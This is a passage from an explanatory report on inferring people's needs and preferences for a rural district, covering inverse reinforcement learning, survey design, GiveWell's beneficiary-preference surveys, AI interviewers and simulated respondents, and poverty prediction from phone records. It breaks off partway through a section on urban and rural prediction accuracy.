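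Cao and colleagues obtained a similar result for people who choose noisily. Observing them in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines their reward function up to a constant. The reward function must be the same both times, which is the hardest condition to meet outside a laboratory. Comparing a village near the clinic with a distant one meets this condition only if people in both villages want the same things, and those in the distant village may also trust nurses less. Observing one village before and after a bus arrives is safer, provided nothing else changed that month.

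It also matters which circumstance changes. The table adds another explanation, in which the journey costs nothing but villagers wrongly believe the clinic has run out of medicine.

| Why most sick people stay at home | Attendance now | With a free bus | With accurate news of the clinic's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer home remedies by 1.386 units | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| They prefer the clinic by 2 units, but the journey costs 3.386 | 20% | 88% | 20% |
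| They would prefer the clinic by 2 units if they knew it had medicine | 20% | 20% | 88% |

A district that tried only the bus and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the village prefers home remedies, when it actually lacks a notice on the clinic door.

Behaviour also mixes what a person wants for herself with what she wants for others. A woman who goes to the clinic every week may be taking her sister's children. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving each agent its own reward plus λ (lambda) times the average reward of the others in its group. An agent with λ = 0 ignores the others, one with λ = 1 gives their average welfare as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λ wants to harm them. The researchers proved that watching a single group leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous, even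 if the analyst knows every λ. If each agent appears in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough, the analyst can recover each agent's own rewards up to a constant, even without knowing λ.

They tested this on randomly generated games and a simulated kitchen of antisocial chefs. In some cases, methods that did not separate an agent's own rewards from its attitude to others produced hostile behaviour when they were supposed to produce cooperation. The idea would also apply to a village, where the analyst could compare what the woman does when her sister is away with what she does when her sister is there. The assumptions fit a village less well, because agents in the model know what the others want and are equally generous to everybody, whereas most people favour their own families.

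### Goals and mistakes

These identification results all assume that the analyst knows how people choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what the analyst can learn without knowing how rational people are. They split a person into a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is what the person does in every situation. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the analyst knows π completely.

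Even then every reward function fits, because for any R there is some planner that turns it into π. Armstrong and Mindermann built three degenerate pairs that would fit anybody. For a woman who stays at home whenever she is ill, they come out as follows:

1. (p_π, 0). She wants nothing, and her planner would keep her at home whatever she wanted.
2. (p_g, R_π). Staying at home earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Her planner is greedy, meaning that it takes whatever pays most at once, so she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.
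3. (−p_g, −R_π). Staying at home earns −1 and anything else earns 0, and her planner always takes whatever pays least.

A sensible explanation of behaviour also has an absurd counterpart that fits equally well. An analyst can produce it by reversing every reward and making the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest. The same is true of the noisy-choice model. Suppose the villagers dislike the clinic by 2 units, enjoy the journey by 3.386, and have β = −1, so that they tend to pick whatever they like less. The model then predicts attendance of 20 per cent now and 88 per cent once the bus replaces the walk. It predicts the same figures for villagers who like the clinic and dislike the journey. The two predictions will also match after any other change, so observing the villagers in more environments cannot separate the explanations.

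When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. But each of the three degenerate pairs is π with a few lines of code added, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be, and a preference for simplicity will not exclude them. It will not exclude the reversed version of a sensible pair either, because its program is only slightly longer than the original's.

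The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could contrive one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. The claim that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible explanation has to include the strength of each human bias. In one experiment cited in support, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would need to include such details.

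No official will conclude that villagers go to the clinic because they hate it, but she rules this out using knowledge of people that she did not get from the register, so the result still holds. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge normative assumptions, and argue that any method of learning what people want must include some. Choosing an assumption is easy when everyone shares it, but harder in a case like that of the farmer with high blood pressure, if he starts on tablets and gives them up after a month. He may have decided that the side effects are not worth it, or he may forget, or he may think he is cured because he feels well. All three explanations fit his behaviour, and officials could disagree about them in good faith. Calling his choice a mistake is partly a judgement about what he ought to want, so the charge of paternalism also applies to the choice of behavioural model.

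### Assumptions about human error, and what they cost

Researchers usually respond by building known errors into the model. For example, most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, but psychologists have evidence that people give extra weight to what is immediate. Skalse and Abate describe several attempts to allow for such habits, including a 2016 study by Evans and colleagues that inferred preferences from people who discount unevenly. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the pattern of errors from data and then the reward function, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

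An analyst can misjudge the errors in people's choices, and small mistakes can have large effects. Suppose half the households offered a water filter buy it, so that on average they are indifferent. The filter costs 10 units and brings a benefit of b every month, starting next month. If households discount future benefits by a factor of γ per month, the total discounted benefit is bγ/(1−γ), which must equal 10. Then b is about 0.10 if γ is 0.99, and about 0.20 if γ is 0.98. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor therefore roughly doubles the estimated value of clean water.

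Skalse and Abate proved that, under all the standard behavioural models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the analyst's assumptions about where actions lead, can make the learned reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. On their scale of distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1, the two can be about 0.5 apart. This can happen because the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour include some with very large terms that cancel exactly if the assumed discount factor is right. If it is slightly wrong, the terms no longer cancel, and the remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

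This worst case does not show how often such errors happen. In 2021 experiments that Skalse and Abate also discuss, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Better models of human psychology are therefore worth having, but a model that predicts behaviour well, or is nearly right, can still lead to seriously mistaken conclusions about what people want.

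Mistakes about which options people have are probably more common in the district than mistakes about discounting. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in 2020 which found that mistakes about options can be catastrophic. The estimate that villagers value a clinic visit 1.386 units less than staying at home assumes that every sick person could have gone. Suppose that only a quarter of them could, because the rest had nobody to mind their children or were too ill to walk. The clinic's register would be the same, but 20 out of every 25 people who could go would have gone, or 80 per cent, and the estimate would be 1.386 units in favour of the clinic.

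People can also explain their behaviour. A villager who says "I would go if someone watched the baby" rules out explanations that a year of attendance figures would leave open. In their 2026 simulations, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combined observed behaviour with comparisons between pairs of options. They note that drivers' values were harder to learn on their simulated road network because those values were correlated. If the fast roads are also the comfortable ones, a driver's route will not show whether she wanted speed or comfort, but her choice between a fast, rough road and a slow, smooth one could.

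Inferring needs from what people say also requires assumptions, chiefly that people know why they act and are willing to say. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. They also describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which answer to a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The villager's remark about the baby is still useful, because the district can test it by offering childcare.

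### Learning drivers' preferences in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, describe what they believe is the largest published study of IRL in a real setting. They wanted to recommend the routes that travellers would choose for themselves. They treated each stretch of road as a situation and each permitted turn as an action, which gave about 200 million situations for the worldwide network. They trained on 110 million routes from two weeks of trips by people using Google Maps navigation.

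They divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward function for each. Each function combined a neural network, which scored roads on features such as travel time, surface and speed limit, with an adjustment for each stretch of road. The adjustments brought the total to 360 million parameters.

Earlier methods either compared every possible path to the destination, which is slow, or assumed that drivers take the best one, which works poorly for real drivers. The team's behavioural model compromises by treating the driver as choosing noisily for the next few steps and following the best path after that. Ten noisy steps gave the most accurate routes, and training took much less time than with the standard method that compares every path. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, weighing the nearby options and relying on an approximation for the rest of the route.

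The baseline chose the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for nuisances such as U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched the driver's actual route exactly in 42.8 per cent of trips worldwide, while the learned reward function did so in 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The reported gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in a smaller area, was 24.1 per cent. These are good results for a task in which one different turning counts as a failure. They also show that IRL can run at a far larger scale than a district would need.

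The learned rewards are not all preferences, though. In tests on driving in nine cities, a simple reward function based on road features matched 45.5 per cent of routes, against 42.7 per cent for the baseline. Giving each stretch of road its own adjustment raised this to 49.3 per cent, so much of the gain came from learning about particular roads. Some of these adjustments made up for errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked the best route as private property because of a gate that never closes. Drivers went through it anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road. The reward reflected the analysts' mistake about where people could go, rather than a preference for that road. This is harmless while the map stays wrong, but once someone corrects it, the model will start sending drivers through the gate without good reason.

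The data are also open to doubt because all the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and many of them were presumably following the app's suggestions. To that extent, the model learned what Google had recommended. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after they filtered out poor-quality trips, the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer. A driver's route is better evidence of what she wants than the time she spends scrolling through an app, but matching that route does not show that it was good for her.

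Route choice is also about the best case for IRL. The map lists nearly every option, and the analyst can see most of what constrains a driver, such as traffic, speed limits and one-way streets. The driver has entered her destination, so her main goal is given and the system has to estimate only how she trades time against hills, tolls or bad surfaces. Trips are short enough for the team to leave out discounting, which removes one source of error. Drivers also get frequent feedback. Someone who takes a bad turning on the way to work finds out within minutes and can try another the next day, so after a month her route is a fairly good guide to what suits her.

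Little of this holds for the village. The register doesn't list the healer, the neighbour with leftover tablets or the cousin who owns a motorbike, and no record shows that a husband refused to pay the fare. The sick person's goal is part of what the district is trying to find out, and the benefits of treatment may take years to arrive. Feedback is rare and misleading, because most fevers pass whatever people do. A mother who treats five fevers at home and sees her child recover each time has good reason to think that home remedies work, but the sixth fever may be malaria.

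## Asking people, or asking a language model in their place

The district could ask the mother why she treats fevers at home. She might answer that home remedies have always worked, or that the nurse was rude to her last time. But her answer would depend partly on how the interviewer words the question, which options he offers and who she thinks sent him. Asking people is also slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask a large language model (a text-generating system such as ChatGPT or Claude) to answer as she would instead.

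### Four ways to ask

| Format | What it can recover | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating ("How good is your water, from 0 to 10?") | How a person feels about one thing, and whether that changes | Seconds per question, even by phone | People use the scale differently, or call everything urgent |
| Pairwise choice ("A water point or a clinic?") | A ranking and, with enough answers, how strong the preferences are | Little per question, but long lists need many questions | It forces an answer from people who can't compare the two |
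| Budget allocation ("Divide 20 beans among these projects") | The mix of projects a person wants | Several minutes and a careful explanation | It rewards exaggeration, and half a clinic may be useless |
| Open interview ("What makes life hard here?") | Reasons, obstacles and needs that nobody put on a list | An hour or more, plus the time to analyse it | Answers are hard to compare, and depend on the interviewer |

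A resident who rates water, health care and roads as equally urgent doesn't help officials choose among them. Pairwise comparisons force her to prioritize, but 10 projects form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, which is too many to ask one resident. Having her distribute beans among the projects gives the same information faster. However, the beans show what she would add to what she already has, so if she puts none on water, she may have a good well.

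Only open interviews can reveal something the officials had not thought of, so it makes sense to hold a few dozen first, use them to draw up the list of projects, and then take the list to every village in one of the cheaper formats.

### How the menu shapes the answer

Suppose half the residents of a village prefer a water point and half prefer a clinic. Officials then replace "water point" with two more specific options, a borehole and a protected spring. The residents who want water don't mind which they get, so they split evenly between the two. The clinic now wins with 50 per cent, against 25 per cent for each water option, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

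The noisy-choice model has the same problem. An analyst who fits it to the first set of answers with β = 1 would conclude that water and the clinic have equal utility. From the second set, she would conclude that the clinic's utility is log(50/25) = 0.69 higher than that of either water source. The model cannot represent that residents see the borehole and the spring as nearly the same thing. She could avoid this by first asking residents to choose between water and a clinic, then asking which water source they want.

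Leaving an option out does more damage because the data don't show that it was missing. The hill village needs a footbridge to reach the clinic across the river. If the officials offer only water, a clinic or cash, many residents will choose a clinic, and the officials may build a second one a mile from the first. Adding "or something else?" to the question takes almost no effort.

### The same score in two cultures

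The hill village and the lowland village could both rate their health care 5 out of 10 on average without having equally good care. In some places people avoid the ends of a scale, in others they tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, and the translation of "satisfied" may mean something closer to "resigned". Statisticians look for such differences by testing whether the questions in a survey relate to one another in the same way in each group. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that scores from samples in two languages are not directly comparable if even the weakest version of this test fails.

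Anchoring vignettes can correct for some of this. The interviewer describes imaginary people, and each resident rates them and herself on the same scale. For example, the interviewer might describe Grace, who lives four hours' walk from a clinic that often runs out of medicine, and Joseph, who lives an hour's walk from a clinic that rarely does. A resident of each village might answer as follows.

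| Whose health care | Hill resident's rating | Lowland resident's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's | 4 | 2 |
| Joseph's | 8 | 4 |
| Her own | 5 | 5 |

The hill resident rates herself between Grace and Joseph, and the lowland resident rates herself above both. So the hill resident is worse off, although each gave herself a 5. An analyst who assumes that the points on each person's scale are evenly spaced can also place the two residents on a common scale. If Grace's situation counts as 0 and Joseph's as 1, the hill resident scores (5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.25 and the lowland resident scores (5 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1.5.

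The method works only if each resident judges herself by the standard she applies to Grace and Joseph, and if both residents picture the same situation. An hour's walk, for example, may sound worse to someone who lives on a mountain. The method would also help with the widow who has got used to hunger, but only if she now thinks so little food is enough for anyone. If she has lowered her expectations only for herself, she will rate a hungry stranger as badly off and still call herself content.

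### Shaded answers and missing people

People who expect aid to follow from a survey have a reason to distort their answers. Suppose ten residents each divide 100 points between water and a clinic, and the district will split its budget according to the average. One woman thinks water should get 60. The other nine give it 50 on average. If she answers honestly, water gets 51, but if she gives it all 100 points, it gets 55, which is nearer to what she wants. Once everyone reasons like this, the average shows only how many people want more for water and how many want more for the clinic. Officials could promise that nothing depends on the answers, but then residents have less reason to think about them. It is safer to include some questions whose answers a surveyor can check, such as the distance to the well.

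Courtesy bias is the habit of telling visitors what they seem to want to hear. People will therefore often mention water to a charity known for drilling wells. The district can measure the effect by telling randomly chosen households that the interviewer works for the charity and the rest that he comes from a university. If 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second name water as their main problem, the introduction probably accounts for the 20-point gap, but the officials still won't know which figure is more accurate.

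Rewording the questions cannot correct for people the interviewers never meet. Suppose a survey covers 800 of 1,000 households and finds that 10 per cent of them lack safe water. If 60 per cent of the other 200 lack it, the true figure is 20 per cent, but officials will report 10 per cent. Interviewing the same 800 again would only make them more confident in the wrong number. The missing households tend to differ from the rest because they live far from the road, speak another language or work in the fields all day.

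### Weighing lives against money in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell, a non-profit organisation that decides which charities do the most good per dollar, has to compare charities that save lives with charities that hand out cash. It used to rely on weights suggested by its own staff. In 2019 it granted $474,374 for a survey of the kind of people its grants are meant to help (GiveWell, 2019). *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. IDinsight, a research organisation that works for governments and donors, interviewed 1,820 people from poor households in two regions of Ghana and two of Kenya, at a cost of about $260 per person. On average they consumed $329 worth of goods a year, and 44 per cent could read and write.

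The interviewers first asked what people would pay to reduce a risk. They described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would lower the risk by 5 in 1,000. Respondents could pay in small instalments over the ten years, since hardly any of them had savings. Those who understood the question offered $393 on average, after adjustment for local prices. A thousand such people would pay $393,000 in total for an expected five fewer deaths, or about $78,600 per death averted. That was more than double the value predicted for people this poor by the researchers' preferred method of extrapolating from rich countries.

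The question was hard. Even after training with pictures, 37 per cent of respondents failed at least one of four checks on whether they understood small risks, and the main estimates leave them out. Those who passed were not fully consistent either. People whose first offer was a 10 in 1,000 reduction in the risk of death would pay only 48 per cent more than people first offered a 5 in 1,000 reduction, for twice the benefit. The estimated value of a life is therefore about $67,000 using the larger reduction and $90,000 using the smaller one.

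The interviewers then asked the same people to imagine making decisions for their community and to choose between a programme that saved more children under five and one that gave cash to more households. More people understood this version (88 per cent passed its checks), but 38 per cent never chose the cash, even when the interviewer raised the number of grants to 10,000. In Ghana, just over half never chose it. In interviews, some people thought that no amount of money could justify passing up the chance to save a life, while others doubted that the cash would reach anybody or that people would spend it well. The choices alone do not show whether someone held a moral conviction or distrusted whoever hands out the money.

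So many refusals made the estimates unstable. Saving one child was worth about 91 cash grants in the whole sample, but 15 in Kenya and 201 in Ghana. The margin of error for Ghana is so wide that the figure means very little. (Each grant is $1,000 in the article's text but $100 in its table of the survey design.) A district choosing between a clinic that would save one child and grants for 60 households would build the clinic if it used the overall figure, but hand out the grants if it used the Kenyan one.

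The two formats also gave different results for age. The amounts people would pay implied that a young child's life was worth 1.1 times that of an adult under 40, while their choices between community programmes implied a ratio of 9. The programme choices even implied a negative value for the lives of people over 40, which none of the respondents' explanations supported. This happened because many respondents always saved the younger group, however many older people they could have saved instead. Redfern and colleagues think the strong preference for saving the young is probably real, since people gave reasons for it, such as a child's unfulfilled potential. That seems right, but people were also considering what they would give up for their own family in one format and what would be fair to everyone in the other.

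GiveWell used the results despite these problems. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, respondents valued preventing the death of a child under five at 4.9 times the median figure among GiveWell's staff, and preventing a death at five or older at 1.7 times. GiveWell raised the weight it puts on saving lives, and IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes how this shifted funds towards health charities.

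In 2025 IDinsight ran new pilots in Kenya and India to test whether better methods would give more consistent answers. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, interviewers had people repeat the question in their own words, gave them time to think, warned them that people answer hypothetical questions carelessly, and in some versions gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. None of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash grants would outweigh one more child's life. When the alternative to cash was access to contraception for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to trade. The interviewers also asked what people would pay for contraception or for treating anaemia, but respondents' knowledge of market prices influenced their answers. GiveWell had expected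 some of this. Its main reservation, given in *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, was that survey experiments might not be the best way to learn about these trade-offs.

Results in Kenya were similar six years apart, which makes it less likely that the refusals in 2019 were just confusion. If they weren't, a district should treat a refusal as an answer, because someone who will not trade a child's life for any amount of cash is stating a priority, even though no formula can turn it into a price.

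### Interviews run and coded by AI

The interviewer is the expensive part of an open interview. AI interviewing uses a language model instead. The model receives a list of topics and everything the respondent has said so far, then either writes a follow-up question or moves on to the next topic. If a woman says she stopped going to the clinic "after last time", the model can generate a question about what happened, whereas a fixed questionnaire would record only that she doesn't go.

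In the largest example, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. In pilot tests, they were as useful for predicting people's survey answers as transcripts from trained human interviewers.

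Studies that directly compare AI with human interviewers are still small. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a trained but non-expert interviewer. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 per cent more text in total. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes the software and apparently the same experiment. It reports that researchers, scoring by hand on a five-point scale how specific the answers were, gave an average of 3.8 to those collected by human interviewers and 3.5 to those collected by the AI. The difference could be due to chance, but with so few students the true gap could be as large as three quarters of a point. An earlier comparison, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), also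 used a small group of students. People who type fluently and are used to chatbots are an easy test for an AI interviewer. Interviewing a farmer in a minority language over a bad phone line would be much harder.

To make sense of thousands of pages of interviews, researchers usually code them, which means labelling each passage with a theme such as "cannot afford treatment" and counting the labels. Language models can do this in minutes, but their errors may differ between groups of people. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which the models' coding errors varied with the interviewee's refugee status, gender and education.

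A model that misses more of what one group says can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose half the men and half the women in a district say that they can't afford treatment, and the model catches 90 per cent of these remarks by men but only 60 per cent of those by women, perhaps because the women put it less directly. The results will show the problem affecting 45 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, and the district may aim its help at men. An overall accuracy figure would hide this error. The district should have people code a random sample of interviews from each group, without seeing the model's labels, and then compare the two sets of labels for each group separately.

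### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey as if it were a particular person. In the simplest version, a researcher writes a profile (for example, a married woman of 30 who finished primary school and farms in Kenya), adds a survey question and asks how this person would answer. The model was trained on a great deal of text by and about people, and its answer draws on whatever it learned about people with that profile. A richer version replaces the profile with the transcript of an interview with a real person.

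Park and colleagues gave a model the transcript of each of their 1,052 interviews, asked it 177 questions from a long-running American social survey, and compared its answers with the interviewee's own. The answers matched 69 per cent of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the researchers described the simulation as 85 per cent as accurate as the participants. A model given only basic demographic facts was 71 per cent as accurate.

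In a 2026 revision, the researchers used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and looked more closely at what the demographic facts contribute. Among 200 participants, simulations given only those facts matched the real person's answers 61 per cent of the time. They matched simulations given no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, so they were mostly describing a generic American. With the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, the match with the real person rose to 73 per cent. People retaking the survey matched their own earlier answers 80 per cent of the time.

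That is a real improvement, but it is of limited use to a district that wants to avoid interviewing people, because the better version requires a long conversation with everyone it simulates. Without those conversations, the district could build only the weaker, demographic version. Park and colleagues suggest that the better version suits researchers who will reuse the same simulations for many purposes. Even that version predicted people's choices in games with real money no better than guessing the average for every person. It also overstated effects in simulated experiments, typically by a factor of about five, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to ask simulated villagers whether they would use a free bus.

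*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated answers with a representative survey in Chile. The simulated answers were more than 90 per cent accurate on questions about trust, but their accuracy was much less consistent on other questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested models from 2026 on filling in missing survey answers, and found that they did not always beat a simple method based only on how similar the questions are in meaning. The menu problem also affects simulations. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews evidence that models' answers to survey questions change with the order and labelling of the options.

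Simulated people also vary too little. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in a survey of 28 European countries and compared the two groups' answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The real answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the simulated ones along about five. The models seemed to base their answers on a few cues in each profile, but real people's opinions are less predictable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several other studies that found too little variety or too much consistency, so the problem is not limited to one survey.

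*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that human data can correct a model's average error but cannot supply information about individuals that its predictions lack. Suppose three villages have true satisfaction scores of 3, 5 and 7, and a model predicts 7 for all of them. A small survey shows that the predictions are 2 points too high on average, so the district subtracts 2 and gets 5 for every village. The average is now right, but the district still doesn't know which village is worst off.

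### Predicted and real life satisfaction in 64 countries

The most relevant test for a poor district is in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and wrote a short description of each person's income, health, education, job, beliefs and country. They asked four language models to predict from the description how satisfied the person was with life, from 0 to 10, then compared the predictions with people's own answers.

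The language models were off by between 1.57 and 1.80 points on average. An ordinary regression, which adds up the same facts using weights estimated from other people's survey answers, was off by 1.37. The gap matters because losing a job typically lowers life satisfaction by about 0.4 points. All the methods did worst on people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the group a district most wants to find, and the language models were especially inaccurate for them.

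The models also understated the differences between countries. After allowing for income, health and other personal circumstances, reported life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions for nearly every country were within half a point of the United States. They were too low for Mexico and Colombia and too high for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Extra income also mattered about equally everywhere in the predictions, but in the survey it mattered more in less developed countries.

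Errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users, which probably contribute little to the models' training data. This evidence is indirect, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models were trained on, and poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways. But the researchers also found a plausible cause, which is that the models base predictions on similar wording. They gave the models invented research papers that linked life satisfaction to absurd traits, such as hearing unicorn voices every day or having a dinosaur as a companion. In three of the four models, predictions then shifted for people with other absurd traits that the papers never mentioned, depending on how similar the wording was. This could explain why the models mostly overrated education, which people write about as the way to a good life.

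When the researchers told Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its errors there shrank but did not disappear. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, though the researchers had not mentioned that region. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), concludes that such predictions should not replace asking people.

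The comparison was a little unfair to the language models, because the regression had learned from 80 per cent of the survey's answers and they had seen none. A regression is cheaper and better for places that have been surveyed. A language model may be the only option elsewhere, but its errors tend to be largest in those places. All four models were also small or are now old, and current ones may do better. Newer models don't improve in every respect, though. In Park and colleagues' revision, answers that Claude Opus 5.5 simulated from demographic facts had only 70 per cent of the spread of real people's answers, while an older model, GPT-4o, showed little of this narrowing.

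### Needs nobody asked about

AI can help to find overlooked needs when people have already described them. Video Volunteers, an organisation that trains people in poor Indian communities to film local problems, used AI to analyse 472 of its videos, only 85 of which were labelled "health". The AI found health problems throughout the rest. For example, day labourers were avoiding treatment so as not to lose a day's pay, and caste barriers kept some people from water. A survey with separate sections on health and caste could easily have missed the connection between them. However, this is the organisation's own account, and it doesn't report how often the AI wrongly identified a health problem.

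A simulated villager offers much less. The validations described here all scored answers to questions that researchers had already written, so they provide no evidence that simulation can discover a need. If a researcher asks the model what the village lacks, the answer will probably include water, health care and roads, because those come up in what people write about poor villages. The district could use that answer to check its list of projects for gaps before the interviews start. But the model has no information about the pump breaking in March, or the nurse being rude to one particular mother, unless somebody has supplied it.

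## Predicting need from phone records, satellite images and government data

Phone companies, satellite operators and governments already hold records that cover most villages, including many where nobody has done an interview. Researchers have spent more than a decade learning to predict poverty from these records. The predictions cost little per household and usually beat chance, but they are much better at separating rich regions from poor ones than at finding the poorest families in one neighbourhood.

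### From a surveyed sample to everyone else

The method is supervised prediction on a large scale. Analysts survey a sample of households, usually about consumption or assets, and with their permission link the answers to their digital traces, such as phone records. They train a model to predict the answers from the traces, test it on households they held back, and use it to score everyone who has digital traces but wasn't surveyed.

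These data sources are attractive because surveys are expensive. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, report that a Demographic and Health Survey, a standard household survey used in more than 90 countries, costs $1.5 million to $2 million. They also cite a 2015 World Bank assessment that found more than a third of low- and middle-income countries lacked adequate surveys and censuses for monitoring poverty.

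Much of the recent evidence comes from Emily Aiken, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, and her co-authors. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the method in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. In early 2023, the researchers carried out a census of about 106,000 households in 201 villages and collected their phone numbers. Interviewers then recorded the consumption of 5,006 of these households. For households that consented, staff at the four local phone companies turned five months of records into 1,578 statistics per phone. The researchers trained a model on three-quarters of the surveyed households and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different random splits.

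The test households came from the same neighbourhoods as the training households, so the results don't show how well the model would work in a district where nobody had done a survey.

### What phone use has to do with poverty

The records list when each call or text took place, how long the call lasted, which mast carried it, and a code number for the person at the other end. They also cover mobile data use and top-ups of prepaid credit, but they do not contain conversations.

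Wealthier people tend to use their phones differently from poorer people. In Bangladesh, the best single predictor of consumption was the average amount of credit a person bought at a time, with a correlation of 0.19. A labourer paid by the day may buy enough credit for a few calls, while a shopkeeper can pay for a month. The next best predictor of a different kind was the number of days on which someone used mobile data (0.13), probably because it indicates who owns a smartphone. The number of people someone called and the number of sub-districts they visited each had a correlation of about 0.10. Trade and salaried work tend to require both contacts and travel.

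In a straight-line relationship, the size of top-ups alone accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in consumption, a share found by squaring the correlation between the two. The model has to combine many weak clues, and their meaning depends on the place. For example, top-ups would be no help in a country where everyone pays a monthly bill.

### Results from four countries

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same analysis in four countries, using data on 528 rural households in one Afghan province, 773 people across Côte d'Ivoire, 5,469 in Malawi's five largest cities and 4,345 across Togo. For each outcome, the table gives the lowest and highest country-level correlations between predictions and survey answers, each followed by its square.

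| Outcome | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0.20 to 0.59 | 4% to 35% |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 to 0.57 | 8% to 32% |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 | 1% to 29% |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 | 0% to 5% |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 | 0% to 3% |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0% |

(The abstract of the published version gives the lowest correlation for consumption as 0.04, which would make the variance explained close to zero.)

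The models best predicted outcomes that change slowly. A family acquires furniture and appliances over years, and its phone habits probably reflect the same long-run standard of living. A month without enough food may leave little trace in the phone records. The surveys may also be partly at fault, since no model can predict answers that people give almost at random. Either way, the results are discouraging for a district that wants to find serious harm. Hunger and depression are closer to serious harm than the lack of a television is, but phone records predicted them less well than any other outcome except income.

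The article gives two accounts of how the researchers chose the best of their three kinds of model. In one passage, they say that they chose it on one set of households and reported its accuracy on another. A later passage suggests that they used the same households for both, which would overstate the model's accuracy, because the best score in a comparison is partly due to chance. The appendix supports the first account. Aiken and colleagues state there that they set aside 20 per cent of each dataset and used it only for the final evaluation.

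In Afghanistan this left about 106 households for the final test. With so few, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.20 could be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The Afghan and Togolese data also date from 2018 and 2019, and people may use their phones differently now.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people in the training data and more slowly up to at least 4,500. Interviewing 1,000 households would cost about $10,000 at the Bangladesh survey's price of about $10 each. National surveys elsewhere have cost $50 to $500 per household, so 1,000 interviews could cost $50,000 to $500,000. Call and text records alone predicted assets almost as well as all the phone data, which helps a district that can't get records of mobile money or internet use.

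### Telling town from country

The model's best result, in Togo, came from a national sample. When Aiken and colleagues looked only at rural people in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlations for assets fell from 0.44–0.60 to 0.32–0.37. In towns they were 0.33–0.51. A national correlation of 0.60 explains 36 per cent of the variance, while a rural correlation of 0.37 explains 14 per cent.

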